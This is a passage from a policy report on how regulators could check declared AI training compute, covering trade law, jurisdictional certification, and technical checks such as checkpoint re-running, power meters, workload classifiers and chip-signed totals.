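The agreement on technical barriers covers mandatory rules on a product's characteristics and on related production methods. It is uncertain whether a training log counts as such a method for a robot. Training determines how the robot behaves, but an inspector cannot read the number of training operations from the finished machine. If the agreement applies, the rule must not restrict trade more than necessary for a legitimate aim, such as safety or national security. The country should also base the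 rule on international standards where suitable ones exist. No such standard exists for training compute, so each country would have to defend its own way of counting.

A country whose rule breaks the basic obligations can plead an exception, such as the one for measures necessary to protect life or health. WTO panels then apply what Trager and colleagues call a necessity test. The panels consider how important the public interest is, how much the measure contributes to it, how much the measure restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

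The risks from the most powerful models should satisfy the first factor. The second is harder for a compute record to satisfy, because a log that nobody checks contributes very little to safety. On the fourth, a developer could offer the regulator a total certified by an independent verifier instead of the raw log. The regulator would have to explain why that was not enough, perhaps because no accredited verifiers existed. Trager and colleagues think import controls based on internationally agreed standards would probably pass the test if they worked. They were defending their own proposal, and a single country acting without such standards would have a weaker case.

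In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that American bans on internet gambling were necessary to protect public morals. It still ruled partly against the United States because the country had not shown that it applied the bans equally to domestic companies taking remote bets on horse races. A compute law that exempted domestic laboratories from record-keeping could be challenged on the same ground.

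WTO members can also invoke national security clauses, which let a state take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. Governments disagree about how far a panel may question that judgement. The Appellate Body has not had enough members to hear appeals since December 2019, so a government that loses before a panel can often stall the case by appealing. WTO law is a reason to write an even-handed rule, but it would rarely stop a determined government quickly.

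### Certifying whole countries

Trager and colleagues propose to avoid most of these confrontations by having each state inspect its own developers. A new International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify states whose laws and regulators met them, rather than certifying companies or models. Participating states would refuse goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified state, and could also refuse to export AI chips to that state. The proposal excludes AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services.

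In one version of the standards, each state would license three kinds of activity:

- developing and deploying models above a compute threshold, for example 10^24 FLOP;
- running a company that trains models with more than a set amount of compute;
- operating a data centre above a certain size, for example 1,000 advanced chips.

Developers would describe a training run and its hardware to their own regulator beforehand, and the regulator would need the technical ability to check that the run took place on that hardware. Data centres would account for every advanced chip they bought and report customers training frontier models. Brazil's regulator would then examine the log in São Paulo, in Portuguese and under Brazilian law, and an American official would check only whether Brazil held a certificate. Blocking laws would matter much less, because the log would never have to leave the country.

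The example thresholds are not well matched. A data centre with 999 H100s would need no licence, but at 40% utilisation it could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days. The developer would still need a licence for the model, but the regulator would have no report from the data centre to check the developer's account against. The figures were illustrations from 2023, and Trager and colleagues suggest that regulators might define data centres by total computing speed instead. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would also require the Swiss Apertus project to get a licence.

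The idea comes largely from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well states oversee their airlines and airports, but it cannot ground aircraft. National governments handle enforcement. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether other countries meet the international standards, and can stop airlines from operating in the United States if their home country does not. China accepts foreign flight-crew licences only if the rules they were issued under are at least as strict as the international minimum.

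The proposal also borrows from finance, where the Financial Action Task Force evaluates countries' controls on money laundering. It examines whether the controls work as well as whether the laws exist, and puts weak countries on a "grey" or "black" list. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. They add that trends in money laundering are hard to measure, so the figure is evidence that pressure can change laws and regulators, but weaker evidence about its effect on crime. The aviation record has a similar weakness as evidence, because aircraft have also improved greatly since 1944.

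*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack 2024) describes a basic and a strong way for states to enforce the scheme. In the basic version, each state decides whether to restrict trade with uncertified countries. In the strong version, a state must write the restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. The ban then applies to violators unless someone changes the law, so no government has to decide to act. But more governments would hesitate to join a strong scheme. Trager and colleagues also warn that if a few large markets left, others could follow, which would reduce the scheme to its basic version or end it.

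Trager, Kreps and Harack's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* lists a fair number of difficulties with its own proposal. The leading powers all want to prevent air crashes, but they have competing interests in AI, and some might use the proposed international organisation to learn about rivals' laboratories. Leaving inspections to national regulators reduces that danger, though the people who write the standards would still need to know a good deal about the newest training methods. A small country might be unable to afford a capable regulator, so the organisation could inspect companies on its behalf. The paper suggests starting with a few major players that agree on minimum rules, but other countries might then see the standards as an attempt by that group to control their industries.

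The trade ban would also be difficult to apply. Trager and colleagues concede software is harder to control than physical products. A customs officer can see where a robot comes from, but cannot tell whether its designers used an uncertified chatbot to write part of its software. A ban covering every such use could affect a large share of manufactured goods, and importers would have to collect declarations from suppliers several steps up the supply chain. A narrower ban on products that contain a model, and on online access to one, would be easier to administer and defend at the WTO.

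Withdrawing a whole country's certificate would also penalize developers with perfect records. If Brazil lost its certificate because its regulator had overlooked one false log, every Brazilian developer would lose its foreign customers. Governments would be reluctant to do that to a large trading partner and would be more likely to press for a correction first, as aviation authorities do. The developer with the false log could keep selling its model in the meantime.

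The importing state would also depend on another government being honest about a company it may be proud of. For this reason, Trager and colleagues would let leading states keep their own assessment programmes, as the United States does in aviation, or make inspection of individual companies a condition of trade. They acknowledge that such inspections would be controversial because they would extend one country's law into another. If a government refused them, the importing state would face the same choice as the PCAOB in 2021, between accepting an unchecked record and closing its market.

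## Whether an inspector can verify a compute log

If the home government drops its objection or never had one, and the developer hands over its log, the inspector has to decide whether to believe it. For the 20,000-chip run in the first section, the log would show about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute, performed over 90 days on H100s that the developer owns.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper about treaties between rival states, says an inspector has to check both that the declared training took place as described and that the same chips did no large undeclared jobs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) similarly separates auditing declared runs from watching what chips do. A developer trying to stay under a threshold gains by leaving work out, so checking only the declared work would miss the most likely lie.

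### The log on its own

The simplest check requires only the file and a spreadsheet. The inspector can calculate the total with both formulas and compare the results. The run had 1.25 million steps in 90 days, or one about every 6.2 seconds, so the log should show roughly 13,900 steps on an ordinary day and fewer when the program crashed. The inspector would need an explanation for a day with 30,000 steps, a moment when the listed jobs used more chips than the cluster has, or a restart from a model copy that the program had not yet saved.

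Any authority could already check training records against one another, and it would find mistakes and clumsy lies. But a match is weak evidence that the records are true, because a developer can make false records agree. Honest records can also disagree, as those for the French model Lucie did, so a mismatch is a reason to ask for more records.

Baker and colleagues also suggest interviewing staff, much as the Coast Guard questions a ship's crew. Large AI projects employ hundreds of people, and an inspector could ask some of them separately when the training run started, how often it crashed and which earlier model it built on. Interviews take little preparation but work less well if only a few loyal employees know the true figures. The inspector also needs a way to speak privately to people in another country.

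### Bills and electricity

An inspector could compare the log with records held by other companies, such as cloud providers' billing records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware by how close they are to use, and places billing records in the closest group.

The developer in the example owns its chips, so the inspector would have to rely on the chip invoices and the electricity meter instead. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that export papers can be forged. Invoices can be forged too, so it would be safer to get copies directly from the suppliers.

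An electricity meter is useful to the inspector because such a large training run uses so much power. Ansari cites the language model BLOOM, whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. At their rated power, 20,000 H100s would use about 336,000 kilowatt-hours a day, before cooling. If the site drew that much for 180 days and the log listed only 90 days of work, the inspector would know which months to ask about. Ansari found no published study of how often a power reading would wrongly suggest training, and wants researchers to measure this before regulators base decisions on such readings.

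A meter is much worse at setting an upper limit on the number of operations a chip has run. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured how much energy an A100, an older Nvidia chip, uses per operation. The amount changes with the number format and the values being multiplied, and a meter outside the chip cannot detect either. In the worst case, the power reading alone could not rule out hidden work exceeding the chip's full capacity in the declared format. Repeating the declared work under the observed conditions, together with other restrictions on the operator, reduced the uncertainty to a few per cent of capacity.

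That would be a big improvement, but a few per cent of a large cluster's capacity is still a lot of computing. For 20,000 H100s, 5% of a year's full capacity is about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The measurements also came from individual chips in a laboratory, so the error for a whole data centre could differ.

### Saved copies of the model

An inspector can use the copies of the model saved during training to check whether it developed as the log describes. Each copy should have the parameter count and step count given in the log. The model's errors should fall along a fairly smooth curve, as they do in other large runs, and the weights should not change much more in one hour than in the hours around it.

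An inspector can also test the log's record of training data. A model usually predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has not seen. The inspector can therefore take the text that the log lists immediately before a copy of the model was saved, and check whether that copy predicts it better than similar unseen text. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed this test in 2023, according to Baker and colleagues, who note that researchers have tried it only in limited experiments.

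The last copy should match the model that the developer sells, because otherwise the developer could hand over a genuine log of a different, smaller model. The inspector can check this by comparing the two models' hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file that change if anyone alters it. If the first copy's weights are not random, the model learned something before the log begins, as Apertus 1.5 did.

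These checks need more sensitive material than a bill or a scheduler log. The saved copies contain the model, and the memorization test needs some of the training text. The developer would probably insist that the inspector work on its premises or on computers that both sides trust. A pass would show that the model went through the recorded stages, which would make the token count more believable. It would not prove that the developer performed every operation it claims.

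### Re-running part of the training

An inspector could check the calculation by repeating the whole run, which would take another 43.2 million GPU-hours, or about $86 million at $2 an hour. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) proposes a cheaper test. The developer saves copies of the model throughout training and records exactly which data it used between one copy and the next. The inspector picks a few of these segments, retrains each one from its starting copy on the recorded data, and compares the result with the copy saved at the end.

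If an inspector reruns part of the training, the result usually won't match the saved copy of the model exactly, because chips round numbers and do not always add them in the same order. Training can magnify the differences, so the error in *Proof-of-Learning* was larger when the saved copies were further apart in training. Making the chips calculate in a fixed way still left a significant error, and it took much more computation and lowered the model's accuracy by more than one percentage point.

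*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) removed the noise in small models. Its method calculates with more precision than the final result needs, rounds the intermediate results, and passes the rounding decisions to the checker. Three types of Nvidia GPU then produced identical models. The largest model tested had 117 million parameters, though, and the model in the example has more than 4,000 times as many.

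*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) also proposes using re-running to detect undeclared training. Each chip would occasionally store a snapshot of the weights in its memory, and the developer would keep a transcript of every run, with its data, settings and saved copies. An inspector would examine a random sample of chips, ask which transcript produced each snapshot, and re-run part of that transcript. A snapshot that matched no transcript would be evidence of an undeclared run. The design needs chips that can store snapshots securely, and manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips without the necessary features.

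The original test was also too easy to pass. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) recounts how other researchers constructed records that satisfied it with less computation than honest training takes. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud responded by requiring the starting weights and the order of the training data to be verifiably random, so that a developer can't choose either to suit a false record. Baker and colleagues call these defences powerful but accept that someone may find a new attack, because the defences rest on experience and not on a proof.

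A developer cannot put training data in random order when the model generates that data during training, as in much reinforcement learning. This is a serious gap for the Brazilian developer's model, which passed 10^26 FLOP only because of its reinforcement learning. An inspector could re-run samples of that stage but would need other ways to check how the developer generated the data.

The inspector must also examine the submitted program, because a successful re-run shows only that it produces the recorded result. The program might not be doing ordinary training, or it might include unnecessary operations. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to arrange their code in a standard structure, with separate parts for measuring errors, calculating corrections and updating weights. They expect unnecessary operations to be among the harder things to detect.

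Nguyen and colleagues tested a complete verification system on three types of small network, with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. The system compares statistics from every training step with those from the verifier's own training run, and re-runs a random sample of segments. Comparing statistics did not distinguish an honest run from an invented one that copied genuine statistics, but re-running segments did. The system wrongly rejected up to 4.4% of honest runs. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model once, mostly because the verifier trained its own model. No authority would train its own model to check a run of 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but it could still re-run a random sample of segments.

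### How many segments to re-run

If a share s of the segments is false, one random draw has a probability of 1 − s of missing them. The chance that k draws hit at least one is therefore:

1 − (1 − s)^k

If 5% of a log's segments are false and the inspector re-runs 60 picked at random, the chance that at least one of them is false is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. This chance depends on the share of false segments and hardly at all on the total number of segments. If only 1% are false, re-running 60 gives a 45% chance of hitting one, and the inspector would need to re-run 299 to reach 95%.

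Suppose the developer saved a copy of the model every hour, which divides the 90 days into 2,160 segments. Re-running 60 of them would take 1.2 million GPU-hours and cost about $2.4 million. If the developer saved a copy every five minutes, re-running 60 segments would take 100,000 GPU-hours and cost $200,000. But a full training copy of this model is about 7 terabytes, so the hourly copies would fill 15 petabytes and the five-minute copies 181 petabytes.

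Nguyen and colleagues reduce the storage needed by drawing the sample during training. At the end of each stage, the developer publishes one hash covering all its copies from that stage. The system then picks segments at random, and the developer keeps only the copies for those segments. For a large model, the authority would have to be involved before the run began, long before the model reached its market.

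The 95% figure assumes that the developer fixes its records before the draw, which it can do by publishing a hash of them. Otherwise, it could correct the chosen segments afterwards. The figure also assumes that the developer cannot predict the draw, so Nguyen and colleagues base the draw on a number that does not exist until the records are fixed.

To be caught, a false segment must also fail when the inspector re-runs it, which depends on how much numerical noise the inspector tolerates. False segments can pass if the tolerance is too loose, and honest developers can be wrongly flagged if it is too strict. If each honest segment has a 1% chance of failing, checking 60 of them would produce at least one false alarm about 45% of the time, so the inspector should investigate a failed segment further before accusing anyone.

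Random sampling is poor at finding work missing from the log. If the developer removed 30 days from the middle of the run, nearly all the remaining segments could be genuine. One of the 1,440 hourly segments would have to cover the gap, and a sample of 60 has only about a 4% chance of including it. Baker and colleagues recommend running tests that need little compute on every segment for this kind of problem. The weights would change far more in the segment covering the gap than in any other, and the inspector could see this from the saved copies without re-running anything.

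If the sample passes and no gaps appear, the inspector can count the operations in the sampled segments and scale up to estimate the run's total. The error should be much smaller than the EU's 30% margin, but the estimate would cover only this run.

### The other three quarters of the year

A 90-day run on 20,000 chips uses about a quarter of their yearly capacity, so even an accurate log of the run doesn't show what the remaining capacity was used for. In the other 275 days, the chips could perform another 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Some of that compute might go to the same model but be recorded under another project's name.

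Compute accounting is meant to check that all declared workloads together use up the known capacity of the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a version in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips do. Inspectors verify the entries, partly by re-running some of the work. The data centre then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

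The register has to be nearly complete to rule out a hidden training run of 10^25 FLOP. Twenty thousand H100s provide 175.2 million GPU-hours a year, and at 40% utilisation a run of that size needs about 7 million. The developer would therefore have to account for 96% of the year's GPU-hours. For the threshold of 10^26 FLOP in South Korea, California and New York, accounting for 60% would be enough.

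Baker and colleagues describe three ways of doing the calculation, all of which are affected by uncertainty about utilisation. In one, the inspector calculates how many GPU-hours the declared work should have taken if the developer used its chips efficiently. If the inspector assumes 50% utilisation for the 90-day run but the chips averaged 40%, the declared work would account for only 34.6 million of the run's 43.2 million GPU-hours. The remaining 8.6 million would be enough for a hidden run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so an honest developer could look guilty. Lucie's developer, with average utilisation of around 5%, would have almost no chance of passing.

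The inspector could assume a lower figure for chip efficiency, but a developer that used its chips more efficiently than assumed would have spare chip-hours it did not have to account for. Baker and colleagues propose basing the assumption on what similar clusters achieve, and helping less efficient developers to reach that level. One of the other two methods estimates operations from physical measurements such as power, and the other compares detailed patterns of power and network traffic with what the declared work should produce. Both need sensors inside the data centre and more research.

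*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes using the data that moves through a cluster as evidence of what the cluster computed. The method does not detect undeclared clusters. If the developer had rented another 10,000 chips elsewhere, perfect accounting at its own site would not reveal them, so the authority would also need audits of the compute that cloud providers supply to each customer.

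### Telling training from other work

Much of a commercial developer's remaining chip time probably goes to answering customers' questions. An inspector could re-run a sample of the answers, but someone would have to store the questions, which may be private. Workload classification avoids storing them by inferring what kind of job a chip is doing from outward signs such as power use and network traffic.

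Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, citing a study of cloud providers by Heim and colleagues. The classifiers were trained on the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains records from a university computing cluster. They used the cluster's power and network readings and measures of how busy each chip's cores and memory were. Ansari considers the method ready for use where operators cooperate. When Ansari wrote in April 2026, nobody had systematically tested the classifiers against operators who disguised their work. Accuracy also falls if a customer spreads training over several providers.

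A 5% error can be large even if no workload is disguised. Mislabelling 5% of the 132 million GPU-hours outside the declared run would affect 6.6 million GPU-hours, enough for about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP. In practice the error might be smaller, since an inspector could observe a long job many times. The classifier also identifies only the type of work, not the number of operations.

Researchers have since tested disguised training. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) cites a public dataset with 930 ordinary and 680 adversarial recordings from an H200, a newer Nvidia chip. The recordings last five seconds each and cover 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) instead uses readings that the chips already report. This adds no work for the chips, but the operator controls the equipment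 that produces the readings.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) summarises two classifiers from that year that were 97% and 98% accurate in their main tests. Both did much worse against some disguises they had not been trained on, although an additional test restored one of them to at least 98%.

In Kimpson's own experiment, the detector instead learned only what permitted work looks like and flagged everything else. On one H200 running a small model, it flagged at least 99.9% of the samples of training, including disguised ones, and gave one false alarm in almost nine hours of permitted work. But the inspector first needs recordings of permitted work from the operator's own hardware. If those recordings are faulty, the detector can miss training without any sign of a problem. Kimpson also did not test the detector against an operator who adapts to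 it.

Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that power readings could expose a state determined to hide training. They thought limiting the network connections between groups of chips was more promising. A slow connection can carry text answers but not the huge volume of corrections that chips exchange when they train one model together. An inspector could check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code. The limit would prevent some large runs, but it would not help an inspector verify the log of a run that has already finished.

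### Totals signed by the chips

A chip could also count its own operations and sign the total with a secret key that never leaves the chip. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but producing it requires the secret key.

According to Ansari, an H100 already has counters for operations, instructions and memory use. They are meant for finding faults, though, and do not protect the figures from a dishonest operator. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that can see the data going in and out. The second processors would combine their figures across the cluster and sign a statement that training a certain model took less than a given number of FLOP. The developer would not have to reveal the exact total or any other technical details. If anyone opened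 an enclosure, it would erase the secret key.

This would answer many of the objections about trade secrets, but nobody has shown a working prototype, according to Ansari. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. Counting from April 2026, that means late 2031 at the earliest and possibly 2034. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists physical tampering, privacy and the long lead time among the unsolved problems.

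Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current chips would withstand a serious attack, because individual researchers with small budgets have broken those of several leading companies. Replacing insecure chips would also be expensive, since four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They see separate devices, such as network monitors and power sensors, as a way to check chips already in use.

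How secure the hardware has to be depends on who might attack it. Ansari argues for the standard used in nuclear inspections, where seals make tampering visible but not impossible. That standard seems enough for a company whose main worry is a fine. It might not be if the developer's government were helping it cheat, and most of these proposals were written with rival states in mind.

### Border post, data centre and future chips

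| Check | What a pass shows | What the inspector needs | Readiness in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic on the log | The records agree with one another | The log | Usable now |
| Bills, invoices and meters | Chip time and power roughly fit the log | Records from suppliers | Usable now for rough totals |
| Saved model copies | The model developed as described | The copies, some training data and a few chips | Limited experiments |
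| Re-running segments | The sampled training happened as recorded | Copies, data, code and a large trusted cluster | Experiments on small models |
| Compute accounting | No time was left for another large run on these chips | A register of all work, and sensors on site | Needs years of research |
| Total signed by the chips | The chips performed the stated amount of work | A public key | No working prototype |

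An officer at a border post could do the arithmetic, or have software do it, and compare the hash of an imported model with the one in the log. A match would show that the log belonged to the product, provided the officer could read the model file. Developers often compress or adjust a model before releasing it, so the log would need a hash for each released version. The officer could also check that an accredited inspector had signed a report on the log. For a download or an online service, an official could check the same report from an office.

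An inspector needs access to the data centre to count chips, read meters and watch for undeclared work. Re-running can happen elsewhere if the developer lets its model copies, data and code leave the site. Scher and Thiergart use the phrase "a tall order" for a data centre that rival states both trust. A regulator and a developer might manage with supervised time on the developer's own chips, although the inspector would have to make sure the developer had not tampered with them.

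A customs hold would be too short for this work. On 1,000 H100s, re-running 60 one-hour segments of the example run would take about 50 days, but the regulator in Rotterdam has four working days to extend a hold. Five-minute segments would take just over four days, if the copies and data were already in place. None of the laws described so far requires a developer to keep those copies or to provide chips for a re-run.

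An officer could check a chip-signed total in seconds, even without understanding the log. The total would have to cover all the training that the law counts, including the training of any earlier model the developer built on. A model partly trained on today's chips would therefore still need the slower checks.
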